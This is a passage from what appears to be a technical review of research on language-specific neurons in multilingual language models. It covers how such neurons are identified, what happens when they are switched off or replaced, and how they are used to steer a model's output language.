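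*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) also reports that English has the fewest LAPE neurons in every model tested. It attributes this to heavy English training producing features that are spread widely through the network. Some less-resourced languages, such as Quechua, Swahili and Tamil, have very high counts in certain models, but counts for Dutch, Malay and Vietnamese are generally low.

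A different explanation is that entropy-based methods miss English neurons. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* supports this. It found 188 English neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, and changing their activations raised prediction loss on English Wikipedia text by 1.47, whereas changing the 61 found by LAPE, an entropy-based method, had no measurable effect.

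The number of English neurons a study finds also depends on which languages it compares with English. When Kargaran and colleagues compared English with programming languages, they found English neurons whose removal harmed English much more than code. In CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2 with extra training on code, English was the only language that clearly showed this effect. So a low count of English neurons in the usual studies does not mean that the model has little machinery for English.

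### How similar translations are at each layer

Tang's group also computed one vector per layer for each question in each language, then averaged the similarity between translations of the same question over all language pairs. In the largest Llama 2, similarity rose quickly in the early layers, peaked, and then gradually fell, roughly the opposite of the neuron curve. They take this as evidence that the early neurons bring the languages together and the late ones separate them again.

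The two curves are consistent with that explanation, but average similarity is a weak measure of shared meaning. If all sentences become more alike in the middle layers, translations will too. A better test is whether a text is closer to its own translation than to unrelated texts. Kargaran and colleagues used such a test for programs written in several programming languages. The share of correct matches rose through most of the layers, with dips near the start and just before the end, and peaked at an average of about 0.9. But that task is easier than matching ordinary translations because the programs used the same variable names.

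Tang's group then tested whether English sits at the centre of the shared space. They took the vector for a sentence in language *k*, subtracted that language's average vector and added the average for a target language *c*:

$$\hat{h}_k = h_k - v_k + v_c$$

Tang's group compared the result with the same sentence in the target language. In the largest Llama 2, similarity was clearly highest when the target was English. In the 170-billion-parameter BLOOM, several languages scored highly, including English and Chinese. They conclude that less-resourced languages are arranged around well-resourced ones.

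This is consistent with a concept space that lies closer to English in Llama 2. But both vectors in the comparison now contain the target language's average. If the English average is a longer vector than the others, it will raise the similarity even if the sentences are not clustered any more closely around English.

The subtraction also suggests a simple way to think about hidden states, as a part for the content plus a part for the language:

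$$h_{i,k} = c_i + d_k$$

Here $c_i$ depends on the meaning of sentence *i*, and $d_k$ depends on language *k*. Suppose the content part has length 10, the language part has length 1, and all these vectors are at right angles to one another. Two translations of the same sentence then have a cosine similarity of 100/101, or about 0.99. A classifier that measured only the French direction could still identify every French sentence, so a layer can represent translations almost identically while keeping their language perfectly readable.

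### Portuguese, Spanish and French in a small model

In October 2026, Martins and Dunn challenged the idea of language-neutral middle layers with four experiments on Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers. They represented each sentence by the average of its tokens' hidden states and standardized these averages separately at each layer.

The first experiment used 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French. Martins and Dunn averaged all the sentence vectors in each language to get a centroid, a central point for that language. They then measured the distance from each sentence to the three centroids. If a layer carried no information about language, a sentence should be about equally far from all three. In fact nearly every sentence was closest to the centroid of its own language:

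| Layer | Portuguese | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 99.99% | 96.5% | 97.6% |
| 8 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 99.1% |
| 16 | 99.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Separation was slightly weaker at layer 8 than at layer 16, but the lowest figure was at layer 2. A second test, on translated TED talks, gave similar results, with a low of 92.1% for French at layer 3.

Martins and Dunn conclude that the sentence vectors are organized more by language than by content. The centroid test cannot establish that, because it never compares a sentence with its own translation. In the example with a content part of length 10, the test would score 100% because every sentence would be nearest its own language's centroid. But each sentence would be about 1.4 units from its translation and about 14 from an unrelated sentence in the same language, so the vectors would be organized mainly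 by content.

The distances suggest that the language part is not tiny. On average, sentences' distances to their own centroid were at least one standard deviation below the overall mean distance. Standardizing the vectors may have enlarged the language part, though, because it gives dimensions that vary little as much weight as those that vary a lot.

The second experiment used 70 short strings that could be either Portuguese or Spanish, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). Native speakers of both languages confirmed the ambiguity. At layer 1, 85% of the strings were closest to the Portuguese centroid. At all but one of layers 4 to 14, most were closest to the Spanish centroid. Martins and Dunn conclude that the model leans toward Spanish.

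The remaining layers do not fit that pattern. At layer 8, 77% of the strings were again nearest to the Portuguese centroid. At layer 15, all of them were nearest to the French centroid, although none could be French, and so were all the comparison strings with clearly Portuguese or Spanish context. The centroids came from parliamentary speeches, so differences in length or style may have affected which centroid was nearest to these short strings. At least in the last few layers, the nearest centroid does not reliably indicate which language the model assigns to a short string.

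In the third experiment, Martins and Dunn put an unambiguous sentence in one of the three languages before each string. They left that sentence out of the average, so the words they measured were the same in every condition. The context still moved the strings relative to the language centroids. French context had the largest effect, though its effect was much smaller in the first and last layers.

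The movement is stronger evidence about the middle layers than the parallel sentences are, because differences in wording cannot explain it. It suggests that attention had brought information about the context's language into the string's representation. Martins and Dunn interpret the small movement at the first layer as a sign that this layer already holds more language information. A simpler explanation is that one layer of attention had brought in little of the context.

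They also found that Portuguese context moved the strings more than Spanish context, and took this as more evidence of a lean toward Spanish. But the Spanish and French opening sentences both meant "There's no way out", while the Portuguese one meant "I informed him about this yesterday", so some of the difference may come from the content.

The fourth experiment extended the test to about 200 languages, with 5,000 sentences in each. Martins and Dunn trained a logistic regression classifier, which weighs the numbers in a vector to choose a label, on 80% of the sentences and tested it on the rest. The average F1 score was highest at layer 1 (0.91) and stayed between 0.88 and 0.90 at every later layer, with the middle layers scoring about the same as the last.

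Writing systems explain some of the variation. Thai, the only language in the dataset written in Thai script, scored at least 0.99 at every layer. Hindi scored between 0.74 and 0.77 because the classifier confused it with other languages in the same script. But Portuguese and Spanish, which share a script and much of their vocabulary, both scored at least 0.93 at every layer.

### Why the language can be readable with few selective neurons

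A classifier can combine thousands of small differences, while neuron counts include only the units with a large difference of their own. Suppose each of the 2,048 numbers in a hidden state differs between French and Spanish by a tenth of a standard deviation. Any one number would be almost useless, since its values in the two languages would overlap by about 96%. If the numbers varied independently, though, the combined separation would be

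$$0.1 \times \sqrt{2048} \approx 4.5$$

standard deviations, and the best classifier would be right about 99% of the time. Real hidden states are less convenient because their numbers are correlated, but weak signals still add up.

A linear classifier can read information from a model's activations even when no single neuron is strongly selective for it. Armstrong and colleagues found this with school subjects. Their classifier identified which of four subject areas a question belonged to with more than 85% accuracy, but none of the 939,008 neurons in three models had more than 60% of its activation in one area. When the team compared languages and code instead, 0.65% to 1.14% of neurons passed the same threshold.

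Hidden states persist from layer to layer, so the middle layers can preserve a signal from an early neuron without language-specific neurons of their own. Neuron counts are better for showing where a model changes or uses language information, while classifiers show where that information is present.

*CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for controlling a model's output language, reports both classifier accuracy and LAPE neuron counts by layer for the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Linear classifiers identified the language with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 onward, before the layers that contain most of the LAPE neurons. The number of these neurons began to rise sharply only at layer 16, and most were in layers 24 to 28. The average directions for different languages also moved further apart with depth and were most distinct in layers 22 to 32.

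Averaging over tokens makes the language easier to identify than it is from a single token. If the tokens' random variation is independent, averaging 25 tokens reduces its standard deviation by a factor of five. If two languages are half a standard deviation apart at a single token, the best classifier would be right about 60% of the time. In the average, they would be 2.5 standard deviations apart, and the best classifier would be right about 89% of the time. Martins and Dunn's results therefore show that a sentence as a whole carries information about its language through the middle layers, but not that this signal is strong at the final token, which the model uses to predict the next word.

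Some of the signal may also come directly from the input words, because a classifier can learn which starting vectors go with which language. The score is already high at layer 1, before the model has done much processing, which suggests that these surface cues are enough for most of the classification. Only the experiment with added context rules out this explanation.

Model size is another limit. A 16-layer model has little room for a long middle stage like the one in the largest Llama 2, where neuron counts stay low for 43 consecutive layers. Layer 8 of the small model may still do work that a larger model finishes in its early layers. The classifier results from Llama 3.1 8B make it unlikely that language is readable only in very small models. But Martins and Dunn's centroid and context results come from a single model, and a larger one might separate content from language more fully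 in its middle layers.

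## What a model loses when language-specific neurons are switched off

To find out whether a model needs its language-specific neurons, researchers deactivate the neurons for one language and then test the model on every language in the study. They usually present the results as a damage matrix. Each row stands for the language whose neurons they switched off, and each column for the language they tested. With prediction loss as the measure, the entry in row *i* and column *j* is

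$$D_{ij} = L_j(\text{neurons of } i \text{ off}) - L_j(\text{unchanged model})$$

If each language depended only on its own neurons, the diagonal entries (*i* = *j*) would be large and the rest would be zero. A large entry off the diagonal means that switching off one language's neurons also harms the model's performance in another language.

Tang and colleagues built a matrix of this kind from the perplexity of the smallest Llama 2 on Wikipedia text. When they zeroed the LAPE neurons, most of the large increases were on the diagonal. The increases were less concentrated there when they picked neurons by average activation value, and switching off Indonesian neurons also harmed Spanish. LAPE produced the same diagonal pattern in BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and Phi-2. The main exceptions were pairs of similar languages. Switching off Chinese neurons also harmed Japanese, and vice versa. In the largest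 Llama 2, perplexity in Spanish also rose as they switched off more French neurons.

### Spillover in written answers

The languages look less separate when the model has to write. Tang and colleagues translated a set of open-ended questions, excluding mathematics and programming, into six languages and had the largest Llama 2 answer them. GPT-4 then graded each answer from 1 to 10. With no neurons switched off, the average grades ranged from 2.86 for Japanese to 4.30 for Chinese. The table shows how many points those averages fell when neurons were switched off, so a negative number is a rise.

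| Neurons switched off | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.84 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| French | 0.61 | 1.69 | 1.22 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Spanish | 0.79 | 1.62 | 1.50 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| Vietnamese | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| Indonesian | 0.63 | 1.09 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 1.32 | 0.06 |
| Japanese | 1.09 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
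| Random | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.17 | −0.26 | −0.13 |

Switching off a language's neurons lowered the model's grade in that language by 1.39 points on average, with the largest fall in Chinese, from 4.30 to 2.46. Grades in the other languages also fell, by 0.63 points on average, in all 30 pairings of one language's neurons with another language's grade. Switching off random neurons raised grades about as often as it lowered them, so losing some neurons does not by itself explain the drops in other languages.

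Switching off Spanish neurons lowered the French grade from 4.19 to 2.57, nearly as much as switching off French neurons, which lowered it to 2.50. More surprisingly, switching off Vietnamese neurons lowered the French grade by 1.00 points and the Spanish grade by 1.02, slightly more than the Vietnamese grade, which fell by 0.96. Vietnamese is unrelated to French and Spanish but shares the Latin alphabet with them, and script seems to matter across the whole table. Switching off one language's neurons lowered another language's grade by an average of 0.87 points within the four Latin-alphabet languages and within the Chinese-Japanese pair, but by 0.42 points between the two groups.

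A grade also combines several abilities, including answering in the right language. With its Chinese neurons switched off, the model answered one question in a mix of traditional Chinese characters and English, which a grader would mark down however good the advice was.

### Neurons chosen by their effect on the output

Le and Li argue that activity is a poor guide to what a model needs. Their method, CRANE, starts from the output and works backward through the model with a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation. It treats the score of the model's prediction as a fixed amount of relevance and divides that amount among the units of the layer below, according to how much each contributed. It then repeats the division one layer further down. The total stays the same at every step:

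$$\sum R^{(l)} = \sum R^{(l-1)}$$

Adding up a neuron's relevance over all the tokens of a text gives one number for each text. Over many texts in one language, these numbers form a distribution, and CRANE scores the neuron by the distribution's kurtosis, where *μ* is the mean and *σ* the standard deviation:

$$\text{kurtosis}(R) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(R-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}$$

Kurtosis is high when most values lie close together and a few are extreme. A neuron with a relevance of 1 on one text in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of about 98, while one with a relevance of 1 on half the texts and 0 on the other half has a kurtosis of 1, the minimum. The rule therefore favours neurons that are highly relevant to a few texts, whereas LAPE requires activity on a large share of tokens. LAPE could select a neuron that contributed steadily to every Vietnamese sentence, even though the kurtosis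 rule would leave it out.

Le and Li normalise the scores within each layer and keep the neurons that score above a threshold. They describe the most language-specific neurons as those with high kurtosis in one language and low kurtosis in the others. But their written algorithm selects neurons using only the score in the target language, so it would also admit neurons with high kurtosis in every language.

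They tested the method on the smallest Llama 2 with multiple-choice questions from a different benchmark for each language. The English and Chinese benchmarks consist of exam questions, and the Vietnamese one tests reading comprehension. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after zero deactivation. Each random set has as many neurons as the sets for the language named beside it.

| Neurons switched off | English exam | Chinese exam | Vietnamese reading |
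|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| LAPE, English | 45.8 | 33.5 | 37.1 |
| LAPE, Chinese | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 |
| CRANE, English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| Random, English | 42.5 | 31.8 | 36.8 |
| Random, Chinese | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |
| Random, Vietnamese | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 |

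The LAPE neurons barely matter for these tests. In all three languages, switching off random neurons did more harm than switching off that language's LAPE neurons, presumably because a random set includes neurons that every language uses.

CRANE's own results are less clear-cut. Its questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%, and the unmodified model scores only about 10 points above that in Chinese and 12 in Vietnamese. Switching off the Vietnamese neurons removed the model's whole lead over guessing in Vietnamese, but also about half of its lead in English.

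The Chinese set did less damage to Chinese (1.6 points) than to English (2.1) or Vietnamese (3.8), and less than random neurons did to Chinese (3.1). CRANE's English and Vietnamese sets each cost Chinese more than 6 points. Le and Li summarise selectivity with a score they call LangSpec-F1, the harmonic mean of two quantities:

$$P = \frac{\Delta_t}{\Delta_t + \max_o \Delta_o}, \qquad R = \frac{\Delta_t}{S_t}$$

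Here $\Delta_t$ is the fall in the target language, $\max_o \Delta_o$ is the largest fall in any other language, and $S_t$ is the target language's original score. The Vietnamese set gets 0.47 and LAPE gets at most 0.03. But the Chinese set gets 0.08 while random neurons get 0.15, which contradicts the paper's statement that CRANE consistently beat the random sets.

Another problem is that each language has a different benchmark. Only the Vietnamese test has passages, so neurons that help the model use a long passage would look Vietnamese-specific. Testing all three languages on translations of the same questions would have separated the effects of language and task.

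Le and Li also switched off the same neuron sets in the chat version of the model. The Vietnamese set was more selective there. Switching it off lowered Vietnamese scores by 12.0 points and English scores by 2.9. Switching off the English set lowered English scores by 3.1 points and Vietnamese scores by 7.0. It also lowered grades for written answers more in Vietnamese (from 7.0 to 3.2 out of 10) and Chinese (6.8 to 4.4) than in English (8.0 to 5.9).

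We would expect this if the model processed other languages with the components it uses for English. It would also happen if the switched-off set included general-purpose neurons and the model's weaker languages were easier to disrupt.

### Large losses in three instruction-tuned models

Armstrong and colleagues found much larger and cleaner effects on prediction loss. For each of English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, they took the 2% of neurons with the highest share of activity in that category. They measured activity as the size of the full product $a_k(x \cdot v_k)$, and they left out the 0.1% of neurons that were most active overall, since removing those harms everything. They then set the product to zero and subtracted the damage from an equally large random set:

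$$\Delta_{ij} = L_j(\text{neurons of } i \text{ off}) - L_j(\text{random neurons off})$$

Averaged over the four categories, switching off a category's own neurons raised its loss by 1.82 nats in Qwen2.5 1.5B, 2.19 in Llama 3.2 3B and 3.37 in Mistral 7B. These increases multiply perplexity by about 6, 9 and 29. Loss on the other categories changed by an average of between −0.06 and 0.01 nats. The largest single increase was 8.58 nats, for Chinese in Mistral. Switching off the same neurons raised English loss by only 0.013 nats.

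The damage levelled off by the time the team had switched off 5% of neurons. Switching off the top 0.5% in Mistral, or 2,293 neurons, already raised Chinese loss by 6.09 nats, compared with 0.57 in Qwen. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more heavily on these neurons. But they tested only one model of each size, all from different developers, so the difference could equally come from the training data.

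Spillover is nearly absent partly because of the choice of languages. English, Spanish, Chinese and code are easy to tell apart, and the matrix has no column for French, Portuguese or Japanese. Neurons that Spanish shares with French would count as Spanish, and the matrix would not show the damage to French. For Spanish or Chinese, Armstrong's group also switched off seven to nine times the share of neurons that Tang's group did in the largest Llama 2, so the effect sizes are hard to compare.

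The team repeated the procedure with the four school subjects, for which they had found no strongly selective neurons. Switching off a subject's neurons harmed the model's performance on that subject at most 2.4 times as much as on the others. For the languages and code, the ratio was at least 37.

The subject test shows that the procedure does not produce a strong diagonal for every set of categories. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference between languages and subjects to the training text. Chinese and English use different tokens, while biology and physics questions are both in English and share most of their vocabulary. But the team measured accuracy for subjects and prediction loss for languages, which may explain part of the difference.

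They also had the models solve 150 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, an English benchmark. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Neurons switched off | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

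Only switching off the code neurons substantially lowered scores in all three models, leaving them 16 to 24 points below the random set. Switching off English neurons left English mathematics scores within 2 points of the random set in Qwen and Mistral, but lowered Llama's by 13 points. Llama also lost 10 points without its Chinese neurons. Armstrong and colleagues attribute that loss to Chinese mathematics in Llama's training data, though they presumed the amount and did not measure it.

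The smaller differences may be noise. With 150 problems, the standard error of each score is about 4 points. The team also drew only one random set of neurons, and switching it off raised Qwen's score by eight problems.

Because the problems are in English, the small effect of switching off the Spanish neurons shows only that the model can mostly solve English problems without them. It does not show whether the model needs them to reason in Spanish.

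### Chinese and Japanese as one group

The overlap method in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* puts neurons that languages share in a separate group. In Llama 3.1 8B, mean replacement of the neurons assigned to a single language raised loss in that language by an average of 1.20 nats and in other languages by 0.006. Chinese was an exception, as replacing the 27 neurons assigned to it alone raised Chinese loss by only 0.009 nats.

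The missing effect appeared when the study replaced the activations of the 232 neurons that the method assigns jointly to Chinese and Japanese. Loss rose by 1.24 nats in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese. The study found the same pattern in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and in Aya 23, which was trained for many languages. In Aya, replacing the activations of the Chinese-only neurons raised Chinese loss by 0.25 nats. Including the shared neurons brought that increase to 2.36 nats, and most of the additional loss in other languages was in Japanese.

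So a weak diagonal entry does not show that a model lacks neurons for a language. A researcher who looked only for neurons exclusive to Chinese would conclude that this model hardly needs any.

Shared neurons matter more for some language pairs than for others. Switching off the 129 neurons that French and Spanish share had little effect in Llama 3.1 8B, where most of each language's neurons are exclusive to it. In the smaller SmolLM3, switching off a few neurons shared by Indonesian and Vietnamese caused heavy damage. Neither language is among the six that SmolLM3 officially supports, and the study's speculative explanation is that the model relies on a small set of neurons for languages it knows poorly.

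The study also divided the neurons selected by LAPE into those its own method had found and those it had not. Switching off the 989 neurons that both methods selected raised loss by 0.265 nats on average in the neurons' own language and by 0.001 in other languages. For the 3,598 neurons that only LAPE selected, the increases were 0.103 and 0.021. Much of LAPE's spillover into other languages therefore comes from neurons whose activations overlap substantially between languages.

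### Random neurons as a comparison

Switching off any large group of neurons can harm a model, so the damage means little unless it is compared with the damage from switching off random neurons. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), replacing the activations of the 1% of units most responsive to grammar lowered scores on a test of English grammar by 7.88%, but doing the same to random units lowered them by 5.82%. About three quarters of the apparent effect would therefore have occurred with almost any units. In one experiment in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026), deactivating selected parts of the hidden states lowered performance by virtually the same amount as deactivating random parts.

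A random set should also come from the same layers as the language-specific neurons. The crosslinguistic study found its models more sensitive to damage in late layers, where random deactivation also did more harm. Many language-specific neurons are in those layers, so comparing them with a random set drawn from the whole network may make them look more important than they are. Armstrong and colleagues matched only the number of neurons. But switching off their Chinese set left English loss nearly unchanged, which general sensitivity in late layers cannot explain. The off-diagonal entries of a damage matrix, which show how switching off one language's neurons affects other languages, thus provide a second control using the same neurons.

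Mean replacement needs a further check because, by design, it moves language-specific neurons far from their usual values. The overlap study moved random neurons from the same layers, each by as many standard deviations as its language-specific counterpart. This raised loss by 0.013 nats, about 1% of the effect of the language-specific neurons. The average rise across the other languages was the same.

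Chance differences between random sets matter most when the effects are small. The overlap study averaged three random draws, and the crosslinguistic study used five for its neuron experiments. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) compared each deactivation with a matched random one on the same 100 examples and applied a paired significance test, which removes variation in difficulty between examples.

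### Zero or an average from other languages

The choice of replacement value can decide whether a neuron seems to matter at all. If $\bar a_k$ is a neuron's average activation in other languages, the two interventions change its contribution to the layer's output by

$$\text{zero: } -a_k\,(x \cdot v_k)\,r_k \qquad\qquad \text{mean: } (\bar a_k - a_k)\,(x \cdot v_k)\,r_k$$

They are nearly the same when $\bar a_k$ is close to zero. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compared them in Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the increase in prediction loss, in nats, for the language whose neurons the researchers changed.

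| Language | LAPE, zero | LAPE, mean | Overlap, zero | Overlap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 1.466 |
| Chinese | 0.280 | 0.332 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| French | 0.121 | 0.141 | 0.297 | 1.208 |
| Spanish | 0.066 | 0.075 | 0.165 | 1.843 |
| Vietnamese | 0.406 | 0.918 | 0.881 | 1.662 |
| Indonesian | 0.239 | 0.336 | 0.419 | 0.605 |
| Japanese | 1.724 | 2.169 | 0.834 | 1.596 |

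Most of the English neurons that the overlap method finds are inactive on English and active on the other languages. Zeroing them changes very little, while mean replacement raises the activation of a typical one by 0.64. The increase of 1.47 nats in the English row therefore comes mainly from switching on neurons that are normally inactive on English. This shows that it matters that they stay inactive, but mean replacement here is closer to forcing neurons on than to removing ones that English relies on.

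The study describes zeroing and mean replacement as giving similar results outside English. This holds for most of the LAPE figures, but mean replacement did 11 times as much damage as zeroing for the Spanish neurons identified by the overlap method, and 4 times as much for the French ones.

A small minority of the Spanish neurons probably explains this. About a dozen of the 616 have a negative average on Spanish, and mean replacement may switch these on, pushing the model toward other languages. The comparison with random neurons cannot rule this out, since random neurons carry no particular signal for another language. The typical Spanish neuron does not explain the result, because it averages 1.17 on Spanish and about zero on other languages.

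Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, object to zero for a different reason. They argue that zero does not really switch a neuron off, because replacing activations with the neuron's 10th percentile, a low value for that neuron, harmed their models more than zero did. Their results are mixed, however. With LAPE neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the 10th percentile did far more damage than zero in a Vietnamese question-answering test, but far less in the Hindi version.

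A low value held on every token is also unusual for the neuron, so any extra damage may come from the unnatural input to later layers. The right replacement depends on the purpose. Setting the neuron to zero measures what it contributes, while using its average value on other languages measures what happens when it behaves as if the text were in another language.

### Predicting text and answering questions

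Tang's group found that switching off LAPE neurons affects perplexity and written answers, while Le and Li found that it hardly affects performance on multiple-choice questions. The models and neuron counts differ, and the tests also require different things of a model.

Prediction loss averages over every token of a text, including word endings, articles and the second halves of split characters. A model needs detailed knowledge of Vietnamese to predict those tokens. To answer a multiple-choice question with four options, it only has to understand enough of the question to rank the right option first. A model could therefore become much worse at predicting Vietnamese and still choose the same answers.

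Mondal and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they used the same models for several tests. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B on English examples of each task, then tested them in other languages. In XNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In XQuAD, it gives the exact words of a passage that answer a question. The table shows the percentage correct before and after zeroing the LAPE neurons of the language tested.

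| Test | Language | Llama 3.1: before | after | Mistral Nemo: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.8 | 80.5 | 79.2 |
| XNLI | Hindi | 75.0 | 74.4 | 76.1 | 74.9 |
| XNLI | Urdu | 70.0 | 68.5 | 66.8 | 66.9 |
| XQuAD | Vietnamese | 41 | 32 | 39 | 13 |
| XQuAD | Hindi | 38 | 23 | 38 | 22 |
| XQuAD | Chinese | 56 | 33 | 47 | 14 |

Mondal and colleagues conclude that zeroing the neurons raises perplexity without significantly harming task performance. That fits the XNLI results, where no score fell by more than 1.5 points, but not the XQuAD results, where every score fell by at least 9. Part of the XQuAD loss is in the exact wording, since Llama's score for partly matching answers in Vietnamese fell only from 73.5 to 69.2. There is no result for zeroing random neurons on these tests, so general damage to the model may account for some of the fall. Still, the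 neurons seem to matter more when the answer is text in the language than when it is one of three labels.

Long answers can also suffer more than prediction loss suggests. When researchers measure loss, the model sees the correct preceding text at every step, so one bad prediction does not affect the next. When it writes, it has to continue from its own mistakes. If damage caused one serious error per hundred tokens, an answer of 200 tokens would contain at least one with a probability of

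$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

If the probability of each correct token fell by 1%, the loss would rise by only about 0.01 nats. This may partly explain why Tang's group found so much more spillover between languages in grades than in perplexity.

Results also depend on how answers are scored. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* used Belebele, the same Vietnamese reading test as Le and Li, and found that changing LAPE neurons lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 4.6 points, whereas Le and Li had seen a slight rise in Llama 2. The overlap study used mean replacement and a newer model. It also scored each option by the total log-probability of its words, so getting worse at predicting Vietnamese text directly affects the result.

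Switching off the neurons that the overlap method selected for a language lowered that language's score on that test by 4.9 points on average across the seven languages, and lowered no other language's score by more than 2.4 points. English lost 6.6 points when the researchers replaced the activations of its neurons. The small effect on other languages does not rule out the literal version of the translate-reason-translate account, because the overlap method cannot select English neurons that the model uses for every language.

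Neurons that are not language-specific can matter a lot for answering questions. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) searched the first 20 layers of Llama 3 8B for neurons that move a sentence's hidden state toward the midpoint between its own language and English. For each of four languages, they zeroed the top 1,000 of these neurons, or 0.2% of all neurons in the model, and tested it on questions it had answered reasonably well. The score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, started at about 0.65 and fell by 0.49 in Italian, 0.41 in Dutch, 0.15 in Japanese and 0.06 in Korean. Zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it by at most 0.04.

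Except for the Japanese set, these neurons' activations barely correlated with the input language, and the Dutch and Italian sets were largely the same. Tezuka and Inoue interpret them as the neurons that bring each language into a shared space near English. However, the languages most distant from English lost the least, which fits this interpretation poorly if distant languages need the most conversion. The comparison does not include English questions, so the neurons may be important for answering questions in general.

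The overlap study also tested mathematics in each language, which the GSM8K experiment could not do. It used MGSM, a set of 250 school problems in several languages, and gave the model eight worked examples in the language of the problem. The table shows how many percentage points the score in each language fell when the researchers applied mean replacement to that language's neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

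| Neurons | English | Chinese | French | Spanish | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPE | 0.4 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 23.6 |
| Overlap, single-language | 12.0 | −0.4 | 11.6 | 8.8 | 15.2 |

The average fall in the other languages was 0.9 points for LAPE and 0.2 for the overlap method. The model's performance on Japanese maths problems clearly depends on Japanese neurons, whichever method selects them. Switching off the overlap method's Spanish neurons made the model solve 22 fewer of the 250 Spanish problems, but this result is harder to interpret because mean replacement may have pushed the model away from Spanish as well as removing what those neurons contributed. Switching off LAPE's Spanish neurons, for which zero and mean replacement have nearly the same effect on loss, made it solve only five fewer.

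The model also had to read each problem and write out its steps in the language of the test. A lower score could come from misreading the problem, worse arithmetic or errors in writing the solution. Separating these causes requires switching off neurons in one part of the network at a time, as Zhao and colleagues did with sets of about 0.13% of the neurons.

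## Steering the output language and improving weaker languages

Switching off a language's neurons lowers a model's scores in that language, but the scores do not show what the model writes instead. Researchers have also tried forcing these neurons on to make the model write in that language or perform better in it.

### What appears when a language's neurons are off

In an illustrative diagram by Tang and colleagues, a model without its Chinese neurons answers in English, but the output they report mixes English with traditional Chinese. They asked the largest Llama 2, in simplified Chinese, to describe reaching the summit of Mount Everest. When they zeroed the neurons for simplified Chinese, the model began with the same sentence as in its normal answer, but in traditional characters. It then repeated the sentence in English and went back to traditional characters, with the Latin letters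 "my" and "ma" in place of two characters in the mountain's name.

The model therefore kept its Chinese grammar and the content of its answer, and lost mainly the simplified characters. A single answer is weak evidence, but it suggests that many of these neurons help choose written forms.

Srivastav got a cleaner switch to English by removing one direction from the last layer of Qwen 3.5-2B. A similar intervention in Llama 3.2 1B reduced the share of Chinese characters from 93% to 26%. The operation moves each hidden state to the midpoint between Chinese and English along that direction, after which the model usually writes in English. Measuring the share of Chinese characters would not have detected what happened in Tang's example, because traditional characters also count as Chinese.

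To test what happens when English itself is suppressed, Gurgurov and colleagues gave 70 questions in English to Llama 3.1 8B and suppressed the neurons of one major language after another.

| Languages suppressed | Languages that appeared instead |
|---|---|
| English | Spanish, French and Russian, in a few answers |
| English and French | Mostly Russian, with some Italian, Spanish and Arabic |
| Also Spanish, Italian and Portuguese | Russian, Arabic and Chinese |
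| Also German, Russian and Arabic | Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese |

Some answers in English, Spanish and French persisted despite the suppression. Mistral Nemo 12B behaved similarly, with a slightly different order of languages.

Setting the neurons' activations to zero did not produce these effects. Gurgurov's group had to set them to −1 in Llama 3.1 and to −2.5 in Mistral Nemo, where values from 0 to −2 had also failed. They do not explain why, but a likely reason is that there are so few English neurons. LAPE finds only 61 in Llama 3.1 at the usual 1% cut-off and 151 at 5%, so zeroing them leaves most of what the model uses for English in place.

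A value of −1 is also something the neuron can never reach by itself, since Swish does not go below about −0.28. It makes the neuron's contribution to the layer

$$-1 \times (x \cdot v_k)\,r_k$$

which is the reverse of what the neuron adds when it is active. The intervention therefore pushes the model away from English as well as removing what the neurons normally add. The table shows which languages come next when a model is pushed off its preferred ones, and not necessarily what it would write if it simply lacked those neurons. Gurgurov's group also report no comparison with random neurons held at −1, so general disruption may account for some of the switching.

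### Forcing a language on

Forced activation holds a neuron at a value typical of the target language, whatever the input. Kojima and colleagues used the neuron's median output on texts in that language as this value. They gave each model only a beginning-of-text marker and had it write 100 texts for each of six languages. An automatic classifier then identified the language of each text. The table shows the average percentage of texts in the intended language.

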